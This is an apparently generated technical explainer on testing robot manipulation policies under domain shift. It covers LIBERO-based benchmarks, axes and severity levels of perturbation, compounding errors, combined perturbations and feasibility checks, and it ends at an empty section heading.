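# Evaluating robot policies under domain shift: varying the test conditions, measuring the loss of performance, and testing safety mechanisms

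## What a test under shifted conditions measures

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, readings of the robot's state and often a written instruction into robot actions. Many policies learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through the task. These policies tend to work best in conditions that resemble the recordings. A test under domain shift measures how much worse a policy does the same task when the conditions change.

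Evaluators might test a policy that makes a robot arm put a bowl on a plate. They first run it from fifty fixed arrangements of the objects, in a scene much like the one in its demonstrations. They then repeat the same fifty arrangements with the lamp dimmed, again with a patterned sheet over the tabletop, and again with the gripper's fingers made slippery, undoing each change before making the next. After every attempt, they record whether the bowl stood on the plate before time ran out. Careful evaluators also record how long the attempt took and, if it failed, at which point.

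An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a fixed start to success, failure or timeout. The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task. The *nominal condition* is the unchanged scene. The evaluators vary light, tabletop texture and gripper friction one at a time, and each of these properties of the test condition is an *axis of shift*. A *severity level* is one step on an ordered scale along an axis, such as a lamp at 90%, 64% or 34% of its usual strength. *Degradation* is the nominal success rate minus the success rate under shift, in percentage points. If the arm completes 46 of 50 episodes in the nominal condition and 33 of 50 in dim light, its success rate falls from 92% to 66%, a degradation of 26 points for that axis and severity level.

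*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these lamp settings in a simulated benchmark whose tasks include this one. An axis rarely changes only the condition it is named for. The axis that weakens the lamp also weakens the ambient light and tilts the lamp's direction. The benchmark's nearest match to a slippery gripper multiplies the friction and mass of the objects by random factors, between 0.5 and 2 at the strongest level. About half the draws therefore give the bowl more friction, so an average over that axis is a poor guide to the effect of slipperiness alone.

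The policies in that benchmark are *vision-language-action (VLA) models*: policies that engineers build on a model pretrained on images and text, and that take the task as a written instruction. One of the seven, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 97.0% of its nominal episodes. Over 22 kinds of perturbation at three levels each it completed 62.7%, a degradation of 34.3 points. (Chen and colleagues subtract the other way round, so the same loss appears in their results with a minus sign.)

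A success rate doesn't show how the robot failed. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, therefore want evaluators to record the share of sub-tasks completed, the length and smoothness of the path, the time, and the type of failure, such as a missed grasp, a dropped object or a target out of reach. Knowing the type of failure can change the diagnosis. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, enlarged the rubber pads on a simulated gripper and found that almost no policy could still put a mug in a microwave. Contact records showed that the gripper picked the mug up but dropped it on the way, which ruled out the obvious explanation that the thicker pads kept the gripper from getting round the mug.

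### The LIBERO tasks

Both of those benchmarks, and many of the evaluations in later sections, are based on *LIBERO*, a set of 130 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built it to study robots that learn one task after another and may forget the earlier ones.

Evaluations on LIBERO usually use four suites of ten tasks each. In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the robot has to put a bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction specifies one by its position. In LIBERO-Object, each task has a different object to move. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout the same but changes what the robot has to do with them, such as "put the bowl on the plate" or "open the middle drawer of the cabinet". The fourth suite originally had 100 tasks, but later evaluators mostly use only its ten long ones, such as putting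 two moka pots on a stove, and call them LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

The robot is a simulated Franka Panda arm with one camera on the scene and one on the wrist. It takes 20 commands a second, and every task has 50 fixed starting states. The simulator determines the outcome by checking a logical condition, which for this task is that the bowl is on the plate. The episode ends as soon as the condition holds, so the check does not cover what happens to the bowl afterwards.

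LIBERO has become easy under nominal conditions. The eight policies that Cui and colleagues ran on all four suites scored between 83.8% and 97.6%, and the top five were within about a point of each other, which leaves little room to tell good policies apart. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard way of training and testing on LIBERO inflates scores, because a policy can do well by reproducing memorised movements. Several groups have since added perturbations to the same tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, varies seven properties, including lighting and the wording of the instruction.

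### Why an early error matters more than in image classification

A robot policy works in a *closed loop*, in which its action moves the arm, the arm moves the objects, and the next camera image shows the result. An error can therefore change the policy's later inputs, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph in poor light still receives the same next photograph. Suppose that in dim light a command puts the gripper a centimetre too far to the left, and the fingers catch the rim of a bowl and tip it. The next image shows a tipped bowl, which perhaps no demonstration contains, so the next command is more likely to be wrong as well. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this pattern under its usual name, *compounding errors*: small errors carry the robot into states that the demonstrations hardly cover, where it makes more errors.

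A toy calculation gives the scale. Let every step add a new position error ε, and let the error already present be multiplied by a factor *a* before the next step:

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + ε, which after T steps gives e(T) = ε · (a^T − 1) / (a − 1), or ε · T when a = 1.

With ε at 0.01 mm and T at 220 steps, the limit Chen and colleagues set for an episode, the total error never exceeds 0.1 mm if the policy corrects a tenth of the existing error at each step (a = 0.9). The total reaches 2.2 mm if the policy corrects nothing (a = 1), and about 38 mm, enough for the arm to miss the bowl, if each step makes the existing error 2% worse (a = 1.02). A shift can increase the total error by making each command a little less accurate (higher ε) or by weakening the policy's ability to recover (higher a).

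The bad case has theoretical support. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study policies that learn only from demonstrations and whose output is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state. They prove that for some tasks the error in execution must exceed the error on the demonstration data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds for any learning algorithm, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The theorem involves no domain shift, since training and test share the same physics. But it is a worst-case result about systems constructed for the proof, and it does not establish how closely a task with a bowl and a plate resembles them. It also does not cover some policy designs now in common use. In the paper's simulations, policies that output a sequence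 of actions and carry it out before observing again accumulated less error than policies that choose a new action at every step.

Two experiments separate the effect of the control loop from the effect of degraded images. Cui and colleagues rotated the frame in which the arm carries out its commands by 2 to 25 degrees, as a badly calibrated camera would. The first image of the episode is identical, pixel for pixel, to the nominal one, and later images differ only because the arm has moved differently, so a test on single images would not reveal the problem. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA model, fell from 96.6% to an average of 67.3% over the five severity levels. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) changed the timing of one camera's images, which were delayed, frozen or replayed while the other camera stayed current. The affected images were normal but out of date, and the same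 model's success rate fell from 97.0% to 24.0%.

The loop can also help, since a policy that receives a new image can correct its last mistake. In the rotation test, the model X-VLA scored 96.8%, down only slightly from 97.6% under nominal conditions. It outputs target positions for the hand, while most of the other models output small relative moves. Cui and colleagues suspect that a fixed target lets each new command shrink the remaining error. They call this an association because X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data.

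### Where the method came from

Robot researchers took the method of graded perturbation from image classification. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a benchmark that applied common corruptions, such as noise and blur, to photographs at increasing strengths. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), Xie, Lee and colleagues separated a robot's surroundings into factors and changed them one by one, both on a real robot that picked up six kinds of object and in simulation, on three tasks from a suite of 19. The real robot's success rate was 91.7% under nominal conditions, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% in new lighting, 80.6% with new distracting objects, 52.8% on new table textures and 45.8% with a new camera angle. These figures are dated, since the policy predates today's VLA models. The samples were also small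 (52.8% is 19 episodes of 36), so the seven-point difference between table texture and camera angle could well be due to chance. The procedure of changing one factor at a time and measuring a separate loss for each has lasted.

### Shift is relative to the training data

The same study shows that whether a condition counts as a shift depends on the training data. Changing the camera angle did the most damage, and every demonstration in the training data had the robot's head, with its cameras, in one fixed orientation. New backgrounds did almost no harm, and the training data contained many different ones. Xie and colleagues used the same patterned paper on the wall behind the workspace and on the tabletop, so the pattern alone cannot explain why it reduced performance by 3 points on the wall and 39 on the tabletop. In their simulation, where the training data did not have this extra variety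 of backgrounds, new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or distractors. A ranking of shifts from easy to hard therefore partly reflects what the demonstrations contained.

*Domain randomisation* means randomly varying conditions such as lighting, textures, camera position or friction during training, so that the policy has met a wide range of them before testing. Yang and colleagues describe it as a common way to bridge the visual and physical differences between simulation and reality. Xie and colleagues trained policies in simulated environments, each with a different combination of such settings. Increasing the number of environments from 5 to 100 cut the largest loss on any single factor from 40 points to under 10. However, they drew the camera and table positions for training and testing from the same range, so with 100 environments a test position was usually close to one seen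 in training. When they widened the range, the loss grew.

A dim-light test is a shift for a policy that wasn't trained under varied lighting but close to routine for one that was, which matters a good deal when comparing the two. Cui and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-Plus, which has the same architecture but was trained further on the perturbed scenes of LIBERO-Plus. With the scene camera in a new position, OFT-Plus succeeded in 78.7% of episodes, against 59.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. It also did better when the camera turned or changed its field of view. On every other axis the two were within 2 points of each other, including movement of the wrist camera, which the extra training had not varied. A benchmark made only of scene-camera changes would have made OFT-Plus look robust in general.

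Both kinds of training are legitimate, but the resulting scores measure different things. Someone about to install a robot in a dim warehouse wants to know whether it works there, however it was trained. To measure how a policy copes with conditions nobody foresaw, testers have to keep the test conditions out of training. *StarVLA-α* (2026) does this by training its models only on standard LIBERO, so that their scores on LIBERO-Plus measure transfer to perturbed scenes. Even then, similar conditions may have appeared in the very large body of images and text on which a VLA model is first trained, so "unseen" tends to mean unseen in the last stage of training.

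### Three questions for an evaluation

A test under shifted conditions should show what the evaluators varied, how far performance fell, and whether a remedy helped. To explain what they varied, evaluators need to report the axis of variation, the severity levels, the range of conditions in training, and what stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues match each perturbed episode to a nominal one with the same task, starting state and random seed, and leave the success check unchanged, so that a difference in outcome does not come from an easier starting position.

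Measuring the loss of performance requires both the nominal success rate and the rate under shift, because neither predicts the other. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the models GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95.0% nominally, but under perturbation one kept 57.4% and the other 49.7%.

The third comparison uses four success rates, measured with and without the remedy under both nominal and shifted conditions. The remedy may be extra training or a *safety mechanism*, which is anything added to a policy to prevent harm, such as a component that blocks actions that would break a safety limit. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of nominal episodes and 60% of episodes in dim light, and adding a safety mechanism changes these rates to 70% and 55%. Degradation has halved, from 30 points to 15, but the robot now succeeds less often in both conditions. Whether the mechanism is worth using depends on how much harm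 it prevents, so evaluators also have to count safety violations in all four cases.

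## Choosing which conditions to vary

Evaluators can choose which conditions to vary by following the robot's control loop, since a change can occur at any point in it. This gives a fuller list than writing down whatever comes to mind, which may cover only things like lamps and tablecloths. Light from the scene reaches a camera, which produces an image, and sensors in the arm report the arm's position. The policy turns these inputs into a command. A controller, the low-level program that drives the motors, carries out the command, and the arm and objects move in a way that depends on their mass and friction.

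| Where the change enters | Example | Range in a published test |
|---|---|---|
| Scene appearance | Extra objects on the table | 1 to 5 objects (Chen and colleagues) |
| Viewpoint | Scene camera twisted on its mount | 2 to 25 degrees (Cui and colleagues) |
| Sensor signal | Image compression | JPEG quality 90 down to 20 (Chen and colleagues) |
| Reported robot state | Noise on the reported hand position | 2 to 50 mm (Cui and colleagues) |
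| Action execution | Late commands | 1 to 5 control steps (Chen and colleagues) |
| Physical and control parameters | Arm moves too far or not far enough for each command | 5% to 50% (Cui and colleagues) |

Evaluators can also vary the written instruction by rewording it, adding typing errors or mixing in irrelevant clauses, but they can easily change the task by accident. For example, at the strongest level of one perturbation, Chen and colleagues delete descriptive attributes and spatial relations from the instruction with a probability of 0.92. LIBERO-Spatial has two identical bowls, so the shortened instruction will usually not specify which one to move.

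Where a change enters the system can matter more than its size. Cui and colleagues added 2 cm of noise to the hand position that the policy receives, while the controller still received the true position, and performance did not drop. When they added the same noise to the controller's own estimate, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT fell from 96% to 47%. A faulty joint sensor on a real arm would corrupt both readings, so the first test understates the fault, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. However, Chen and colleagues measured a large loss of performance when they corrupted only the policy's reading, with more noise on the angles.

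### Making the change in a simulator

A simulator stores the lamps, surfaces and bodies of a scene as numbers and image files, which a test script can overwrite before an episode starts. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, did this for ten tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated arm tasks that runs on the same physics engine as LIBERO. To change the lighting, they drew the strength of the lamp's red, green and blue light separately, each between 0.3 and 1.0, so the light varied in hue as well as brightness. They drew the strength of the lamp's highlights between 0.1 and 0.5, moved the lamp up to 2 units sideways, set its height between 0.5 and 3 units, and turned it at random.

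For a texture change, the script replaces the image stretched over the tabletop. Tsagkas and colleagues used 30 such images, some similar to the one in the demonstrations and others with vivid patterns. Policies sometimes failed on the similar images and succeeded on the vivid ones. Textures have no obvious order from mild to severe, so texture changes are harder to grade than lighting changes, where a lamp can be dimmed in steps.

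A change to a physical parameter can be a single multiplication. To make the arm respond too strongly or too weakly, Cui and colleagues replace each motion command *a*, which lies between −1 and 1, with

a′ = clip((1 + d·v) · a, −1, 1),

where *v* is 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 or 0.50 and *d* is +1 or −1 for the whole episode. "Clip" means that anything beyond the limits is cut back to them. With *v* at 0.50, a command of 0.4 becomes either 0.6 or 0.2. The limits also restrict what a policy can do about the fault. If the arm moves half as far as it should, a policy can double a command of 0.4, but it can't double a command of 0.8.

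Some parameters affect more than the property under test. Cui and colleagues tried control rates from 5 to 100 commands a second. At LIBERO's standard rate of 20, an episode of 220 steps lasts 11 seconds. If they had kept the limit at 220 steps, the robot would have had only 2.2 seconds at the highest rate, and most failures would have happened because time ran out. They fixed the limit at 11 seconds instead, which gives 55 steps at the lowest rate and 1,100 at the highest.

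### Changing the scene or filtering the image

Evaluators can also alter the finished image instead of the scene, by darkening its pixels, blurring it or covering part of it. This isn't equivalent to changing the scene, though the result may look similar. At their strongest shadow level, Chen and colleagues cut the lamp to 34% and the ambient light to 50%. Suppose a spot on the table receives 0.6 units of light from the lamp and 0.2 from the surroundings, while a spot in the bowl's shadow receives only the 0.2. The open spot is four times as bright as the shadow before the change (0.8 against 0.2) and about three times as bright afterwards (0.304 against 0.1). A filter that multiplies every pixel by 0.38 gives the open spot the same brightness but leaves the ratio at four to one. The filter also can't move the shadow, whereas the change in the scene does so by tilting the lamp up to 30 degrees.

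A change in the scene affects every camera consistently, while an image filter affects only the images evaluators apply it to. The two methods also differ when they cover part of the view. Chen and colleagues draw a polygon over up to 40% of the image, which tests whether the policy can work with less of the picture. A real box in front of the camera would also block part of the view, but the arm could hit it.

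Filtering is the right method when the fault is in the camera or its connection, as with an out-of-focus lens or a compressed video link. It also works on a real robot, because a program can alter the robot's images without anyone touching the room. Evaluators need to report which method they used, because it isn't always clear from a category's name. Of the ten perturbations that Chen and colleagues file under "vision", six alter the image, while brightness, shadow, camera shake and camera position alter the simulated scene, so an average over the category mixes the two methods. Fei and colleagues treat light and background texture as separate axes from sensor noise, which covers blur and similar distortions of the input image.

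### Faults the camera can and cannot see

Cui and colleagues sort their eleven hardware axes by whether introducing a fault changes the camera images when the arm and the objects stay still. Six axes are *observable*, meaning that at least one image changes: the scene camera's direction, position, and field of view; the mounting of the wrist camera; the position of the robot's base; and the height of the table. Four are *latent*, meaning that every image stays the same: a rotated frame for the arm's commands, commands that come out too strong or too weak, a different control rate, and noise in the reported state. The remaining axis, worn or oversized gripper pads, is *weakly observable* because the pads show up only in close-range views from the wrist camera.

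The distinction matters because the two kinds of fault require different behaviour from the policy. Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) define the perturbations in *THE COLOSSEUM* as *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs differ from those in training but the right action for any given input stays the same. For example, dimming a lamp darkens the image, but the robot should still reach for the bowl in the same way. A weakened arm is not covariate shift, because the same image now requires a larger command. The policy can detect this fault only from its effects, such as the arm moving less than it should have.

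Training on a wider variety of images therefore doesn't directly help a policy handle a latent fault. OFT-Plus, which had extra training on perturbed scenes, did no better than OpenVLA-OFT when the command frame was rotated. This is weak evidence, though, because OFT-Plus also did no better under the wrist-camera fault, which is visible.

The same test can sort the axes of other benchmarks. A change in an object's mass or friction does not alter the first image, so it is latent until the object slips or drags. Pumacay and colleagues nevertheless list both properties under their definition of covariate shift. Whether a change is latent also depends on the robot's cameras. For a policy with no wrist camera, worn gripper pads are probably a fully latent fault.

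### What five benchmarks cover

Pumacay and colleagues built COLOSSEUM on RLBench, an older set of simulated tasks. By their count, earlier benchmarks of this kind had 3 to 11 types of perturbation, and none varied physical properties. The policies they tested predate the current VLA models, so the benchmark is now mainly of interest for its design. The other four benchmarks build on LIBERO. The newest, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), adds changes that happen while the robot is working.

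| Benchmark | Test tasks | What the evaluators vary | Mass or friction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLOSSEUM (Pumacay and colleagues) | 20 from RLBench | 14 axes: colour, texture and size of the object the robot handles and of the object that receives it (6); light, table, walls, distractors and camera (6); physical properties (2) | Yes, as separate axes |
| LIBERO-Plus (Fei and colleagues) | Four LIBERO suites | 7 axes: object layout, camera, robot's starting pose, instruction, light, background texture, image noise | No |
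| LIBERO-MOR (Chen and colleagues) | 40 from LIBERO | 22 perturbations: vision (10), language (4), reported robot state (3), action (3), environment (2) | Yes, both at once |
| LIBERO-RIG (Cui and colleagues) | 40 from LIBERO | 11 axes of the robot's hardware and its set-up | No |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | 8 from LIBERO | 22 shifts present from the start and 20 that occur during the episode | No |

The number of axes in a benchmark is a poor guide to how precisely it measures each one. Chen and colleagues run every policy on 40 tasks with 22 perturbations, three levels and five seeds, for a total of 13,200 perturbed episodes, or 200 per perturbation at each level. Cui and colleagues have half as many axes but run 500 episodes per suite at every level, so most axes get 2,000 episodes per level. They tested nine models and give nominal success rates of 93% to 98% in the text, but that range excludes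 NORA and MolmoAct, which both score below 85% in the results table.

Two benchmarks can also use the same name, such as "camera position", for very different tests. LIBERO-MOR shifts the scene camera by up to 5 cm and 15 degrees, while LIBERO-RIG can move it 50 degrees around the workspace and 1.6 times as far away. A policy that copes with the first test may fail the second.

A benchmark's overall score also depends on its mix of perturbations. Chen and colleagues give every perturbation equal weight, so vision accounts for 10/22 of the score and the environment for only 2/22. They point out that a deployment with frequent communication delays would need a different mix.

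Friction is the largest gap in the table for anyone worried about a slippery gripper. COLOSSEUM samples the friction coefficient from a narrow range, 0.75 to 1.0, and only in tasks where an object slides. LIBERO-MOR uses a wider range but varies mass in the same episodes.

### Changes before the episode and changes during it

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* distinguishes static shifts from runtime interventions. A static shift, such as a lamp that is dim from the start, keeps the same settings, or the same rule for producing faults, throughout the episode. A runtime intervention, such as someone switching the lamp off halfway through a grasp, starts when events in the episode satisfy a trigger condition. Different policies can therefore encounter the same disturbance at different times, and a policy that fails early enough may never encounter it.

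The benchmark contains matched pairs, such as moving the target object before the start and moving it during the episode. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 36% of episodes with the first change and 5% with the second. With the camera, the earlier change can be the harder one. LingBot-VA, a policy that also predicts how the scene will develop, succeeded in 6.3% of episodes when the camera had moved beforehand and 60.8% when it moved partway through, plausibly because the policy had already done part of the task in the normal view. The two changes in a pair may also differ in size, so the pairs don't isolate the effect of timing. They do show that both versions need to be tested, even if a policy does well on one.

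### One change at a time, or several together

Most of these evaluations change one condition per episode. If success falls from 92% to 66% when only the lamp has changed, the lamp caused the drop, unless the drop is due to chance. If the evaluators had also changed the tablecloth and the camera, they would not know which change caused the drop or what to repair.

Conditions rarely change one at a time in deployment. In COLOSSEUM, single perturbations lowered the success rate by 30% to 50%, and several at once lowered it by more than 75%. A combined loss this large can occur even if the changes don't make each other worse. If three changes act independently and each leaves 60% of the original success rate, all three together leave 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, a loss of 78%.

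To detect a real interaction, evaluators need a prediction for the case in which there is none. Fei and colleagues supply one. They define a *compositionality gap* as the covariance between the presence of two perturbations among successful episodes. Let s₀₀ be the nominal success rate, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates under each perturbation alone, s₁₁ the rate under both, and S the sum of all four. The gap then works out as

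Δ = (s₀₀ · s₁₁ − s₁₀ · s₀₁) / S².

The interaction between two perturbations is zero when s₁₁ = s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀, meaning that each perturbation removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. If a policy scores 90% nominally, 70% in dim light and 60% with a new camera position, its expected score under both changes without an interaction is 70 × 60 / 90, or about 47%. A measured rate of 30% would mean that the changes make each other's effects worse.

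*LIBERO-Pro2.0* makes a simpler comparison by subtracting the lower of the single rates from the combined rate. In the same example, subtracting 60% from 47% gives −13 points, although there is no interaction. The paper acknowledges that a negative value doesn't establish an interaction.

Some of its combinations fall far below the neutral prediction. The policy π0.5 scored 93.3% nominally, 92.5% with a recoloured object, and 70.0% under a shift from the benchmark's "condition" category. The neutral prediction for the pair is 69%, but the measured rate was 12.5%. All five policies tested on this pair scored between 9% and 13%, although their scores differ a good deal elsewhere. With eight test tasks, a policy that always solved one task and never solved the others would score exactly 12.5%. So the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible, or broken the test in some other way,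 rather than revealed a strong interaction. Reviewers checked 1,648 perturbed tasks over six rounds. Applying 42 single changes to 40 tasks gives at most 1,680, which suggests that the review covered single changes only. Combinations need a separate check that the robot can still do the task.

The other obstacle is the number of conditions. With *k* axes at *L* levels each, there are k · L single changes, k(k − 1)/2 · L² pairs, and (L + 1)^k combinations, including the nominal condition. LIBERO-RIG has eleven axes with five levels each, which gives 55 single changes, 1,375 pairs and about 363 million combinations. Even testing only the pairs would take 2.75 million episodes per policy, at 2,000 episodes per pair.

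A sensible compromise is to vary each axis alone and then test a few combinations. Some combinations should be changes that occur together in deployment, such as low sun and long shadows. Others can pair the axes that reduced performance most on their own. Evaluators who mainly want to know how often the robot will succeed on site can instead draw random combinations in the proportions they expect there, though the results won't show much about what causes failures.

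### Whether training included the perturbation

Benchmarks differ in whether they let a policy train on the kinds of perturbation used in the test. COLOSSEUM prescribes 100 training demonstrations per task, all without perturbations, and then tests each axis on a fixed set of 25 episodes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* provides 39,390 training demonstrations recorded under its own perturbations. Its eight test tasks are not among the 32 training tasks, but the kinds of perturbation are the same.

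Further training on a benchmark's tasks can greatly raise a policy's success rate. In one experiment, the benchmark's developers trained π0.5 further on eight of the 32 tasks, with ten demonstrations per task, and tested it on five kinds of perturbation. Its success rate on the test tasks rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the arm's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a displaced camera. Its average over all five kinds was 70.1%, while five policies without this training, including the original π0.5, scored between 28.0% and 47.9%.

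Two other results in the same benchmark suggest that such a benefit may not carry over from one benchmark to another. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the four ordinary LIBERO suites averaged 59.3% over the 22 static shifts of LIBERO-Pro2.0. A version trained on the perturbed scenes of LIBERO-Plus averaged 59.2%, even though LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro2.0 both vary the camera, the background and the wording of the instruction. The second version would probably have scored higher than the first on LIBERO-Plus itself.

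### A procedure for a given deployment

Suppose a company has trained a robot arm in a laboratory to put bowls on plates and wants to install it beside a window in a canteen. The company can choose which conditions to vary as follows.

1. Go round the control loop and write down what differs between the laboratory and the canteen, and what is likely to drift over the following months. The list might include sunlight from one side, patterned trays, a compressed video link, a camera that cleaners knock out of position, wet bowls, and a controller that runs at a different rate.

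2. Measure the range of each change on site where possible, for example with a light meter over a whole day. Published ranges are a starting point at best. Cui and colleagues state that they don't claim even their mildest levels represent measured drift in real robots.

3. Make each change at the point where it would really occur. The sunlight belongs in the simulated scene, the compression in the image, and the wetness in the friction between the bowl and the gripper, with the bowl's mass held fixed.

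4. Mark each axis as visible or invisible to the robot's own cameras, and keep some invisible ones even if they seem harmless. Cui and colleagues recorded a prediction that changes in the control rate would have only a mild effect. At a quarter of the usual rate, the average success rate fell by 78 points.

5. Compare the list with the training data. An axis that the training covered can stay, but its result belongs in a separate column. At least one plausible change should stay out of training altogether.

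6. Decide which changes the robot may meet in the middle of a task. The sun can go behind a cloud during a grasp, so light needs a runtime version as well as a static one. The trays will not change pattern halfway through.

7. Run each axis alone, then the combinations that the canteen is likely to produce, such as low sun and wet bowls at breakfast. Six axes at three levels, plus the nominal condition, make 19 conditions, or 950 episodes at 50 each. Testing every combination of the six would take 204,800.

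8. Fix the list and the settings for every episode before looking at any results. Otherwise it is tempting to drop an axis as unrealistic once the policy has failed on it.

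## Setting severity levels and checking that the task can still be done

Once the company has listed the conditions for the canteen, it has to decide how much to vary each one. Every policy passes if a change is too small, but if the change makes the task impossible, the company can't learn anything about the policy from a success rate of zero. A useful scale starts near the drift that a robot meets in ordinary use and ends just before the task becomes impossible.

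Severity levels should be in physical units, such as degrees, millimetres or a percentage of the lamp's normal output. The company can then compare a level with a measurement taken on site, which it couldn't do with a label like "medium".

Cui and colleagues start their scales with small changes, such as a 2-degree camera twist or a 1 cm shift of the robot's base, so that the first level comes before the policies fail. Averaged over eight models and all eleven axes, the success rate fell from 93.2% to only 91.4% at level 1, and to 50.9% at level 5. If the first level had already caused a 40-point loss, the results would not show how severe a change must be before performance starts to drop.

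Most properties can change in two directions, and one direction can have a much larger effect than the other. Cui and colleagues replayed recorded demonstrations with worn and with oversized gripper pads. At every level of wear, the replays succeeded 89% to 100% as often as with normal pads. With the largest pads, they succeeded only 37% to 72% as often. Averaging over both directions would suggest a moderate sensitivity to pad size, although only oversized pads do much harm.

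Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an equal change in the opposite direction. A 50% error in the strength of a command makes it either 1.5 or 0.5 times as strong, but the opposite of halving is doubling. Cui and colleagues multiply or divide the camera's distance from the workspace by the same factor, up to 1.6. This is probably better for lamps too.

### Three scales from LIBERO-RIG

| Level | Camera twist | Error in command strength | Commands per second (normally 20) | OpenVLA-OFT's success at that rate |
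|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2° | ±5% | 25 | 96.2% |
| 2 | 5° | ±10% | 10 | 60.2% |
| 3 | 10° | ±20% | 50 | 77.6% |
| 4 | 15° | ±30% | 5 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 25° | ±50% | 100 | 52.8% |

The success rates are for LIBERO-Spatial, where OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.0% under nominal conditions.

A camera can tilt up or down (pitch), turn left or right (yaw) and rotate about its line of sight (roll). For a twist of *v* degrees, Cui and colleagues change all three at once:

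pitch, yaw and roll each change by ±v/√3, so the total is √(3 · (v/√3)²) = v.

At level 3, each angle changes by about 5.8 degrees. The sign of each angle varies independently, which gives eight directions of twist. The sum is exact only for small angles, but even at 25 degrees it is accurate to within a few percent. On this scale, OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 97.4% at level 1 to 93.0%, 72.6%, 58.0% and 33.2% at levels 2 to 5, so the five levels cover most of the decline.

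The scale for command strength is simpler. Each command is multiplied by 1 + *d*·*v*, where *v* is the error in the table and *d* sets its direction.

The severity levels change the control rate from its normal 20 by factors of 1.25, 2, 2.5, 4 and 5. They alternate between too fast and too slow, so the rates look out of order. Slow control hurts performance more because each command acts for longer and the arm overshoots. Level 4 is therefore far harder than level 5, and Cui and colleagues ask readers to go by the rate, not the level number. A graph of these results should have the rate on its horizontal axis, with 20 in the middle.

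### Why level 3 on one axis isn't level 3 on another

Level 3 is a 10-degree twist on one axis and a 20% error on another, and there is no common scale for comparing the two. At level 3, the eight models averaged 44.8% with the camera in a new position and 90.8% with the wrong command strength. This doesn't show that camera position matters more in general, because the gap would have been smaller if the designers had put the 50% error in command strength at level 3. The ranking of the axes can also change from one level to the next. The control rate is only the sixth most harmful axis at level 3, where the robot runs at 50 commands a second, but the most harmful at level 4, where it runs at 5.

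Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, come closer to a common scale. They divide each change Δp by a typical size σ for that parameter and combine the results into one distance:

u = Δp/σ for each parameter, and r = √(u₁² + u₂² + …).

Their three severity levels are r = 2, 4 and 8. For lamp intensity, σ is a quarter of an exposure value, a photographic unit in which each step doubles or halves the light. A lighting change at r = 8 in intensity alone is therefore two exposure values, which makes the lamp four times as bright or a quarter as bright. Other lighting changes at r = 8 combine smaller differences in intensity, hue and the lamp's height.

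For faults in carrying out commands, Sawada and Kasahara set σ by playing fixed command sequences and measuring how far the hand strayed from its path. They chose σ so that the three levels cause errors of about 10, 20 and 40 mm. A delay can then be compared with a wrong command strength, but neither can be compared this way with a change in lighting. The same problem arises between cameras and lighting. At r = 8, the model UniVLA succeeded in 3.8% of episodes with camera changes and 88.8% with lighting changes. The policy may cope better with lighting changes, or the σ for cameras may represent a more severe change.

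As with camera position, benchmarks differ in how much they change command strength. Sawada and Kasahara change it by at most about 8%, which falls between levels 1 and 2 in LIBERO-RIG.

Policies can be reliably compared with each other on one axis. To compare axes, the company can use the values it measured. If cleaners knock the camera by up to 5 degrees and the arm's commands are off by up to 20%, the company should compare the performance losses at those two values, even though one is level 2 and the other is level 3.

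### Replaying a demonstration with the fault cancelled

A feasibility check is a test that the task can still be done under the perturbation. For a fault in how the arm carries out commands, Cui and colleagues start from a human demonstration and cancel the fault exactly:

1. Replay the recorded commands without any fault, and count the successes. This is the baseline.
2. Apply the reverse of the fault to every recorded command. If the fault turns commands by an angle θ, turn them by −θ first. If it multiplies them by 1 + d·v, divide them by that number.
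3. Switch the fault on and replay the altered commands.
4. Divide the new success rate by the baseline.

In theory the two changes cancel, so the replay mainly tests whether the altered commands stay within the robot's limits and whether the code works correctly. With the command frame turned by 10 or 25 degrees, the replays succeeded at 93% to 107% of the baseline rate. With a 50% error in command strength, they succeeded at 94% to 100% of the baseline rate, even though doubling a command to compensate can push it past the robot's limits.

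A figure above 100% can arise by chance, even if the fault didn't help. A replay issues its commands without reacting to what happens, so it sometimes fails even without a fault. With 20 fault-free replays per suite, the success rate was 70% on LIBERO-10 and between 85% and 90% on the other suites. On LIBERO-10, 70% is 14 successes, so one more success under a fault gives 107% of the baseline and one fewer gives 93%. The check can rule out a fault that makes most of the tasks impossible, but it can't detect a small effect. It also shows only that the task is possible for a controller that knows the fault, whereas a policy isn't told about it.

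### Where the checks misled their authors

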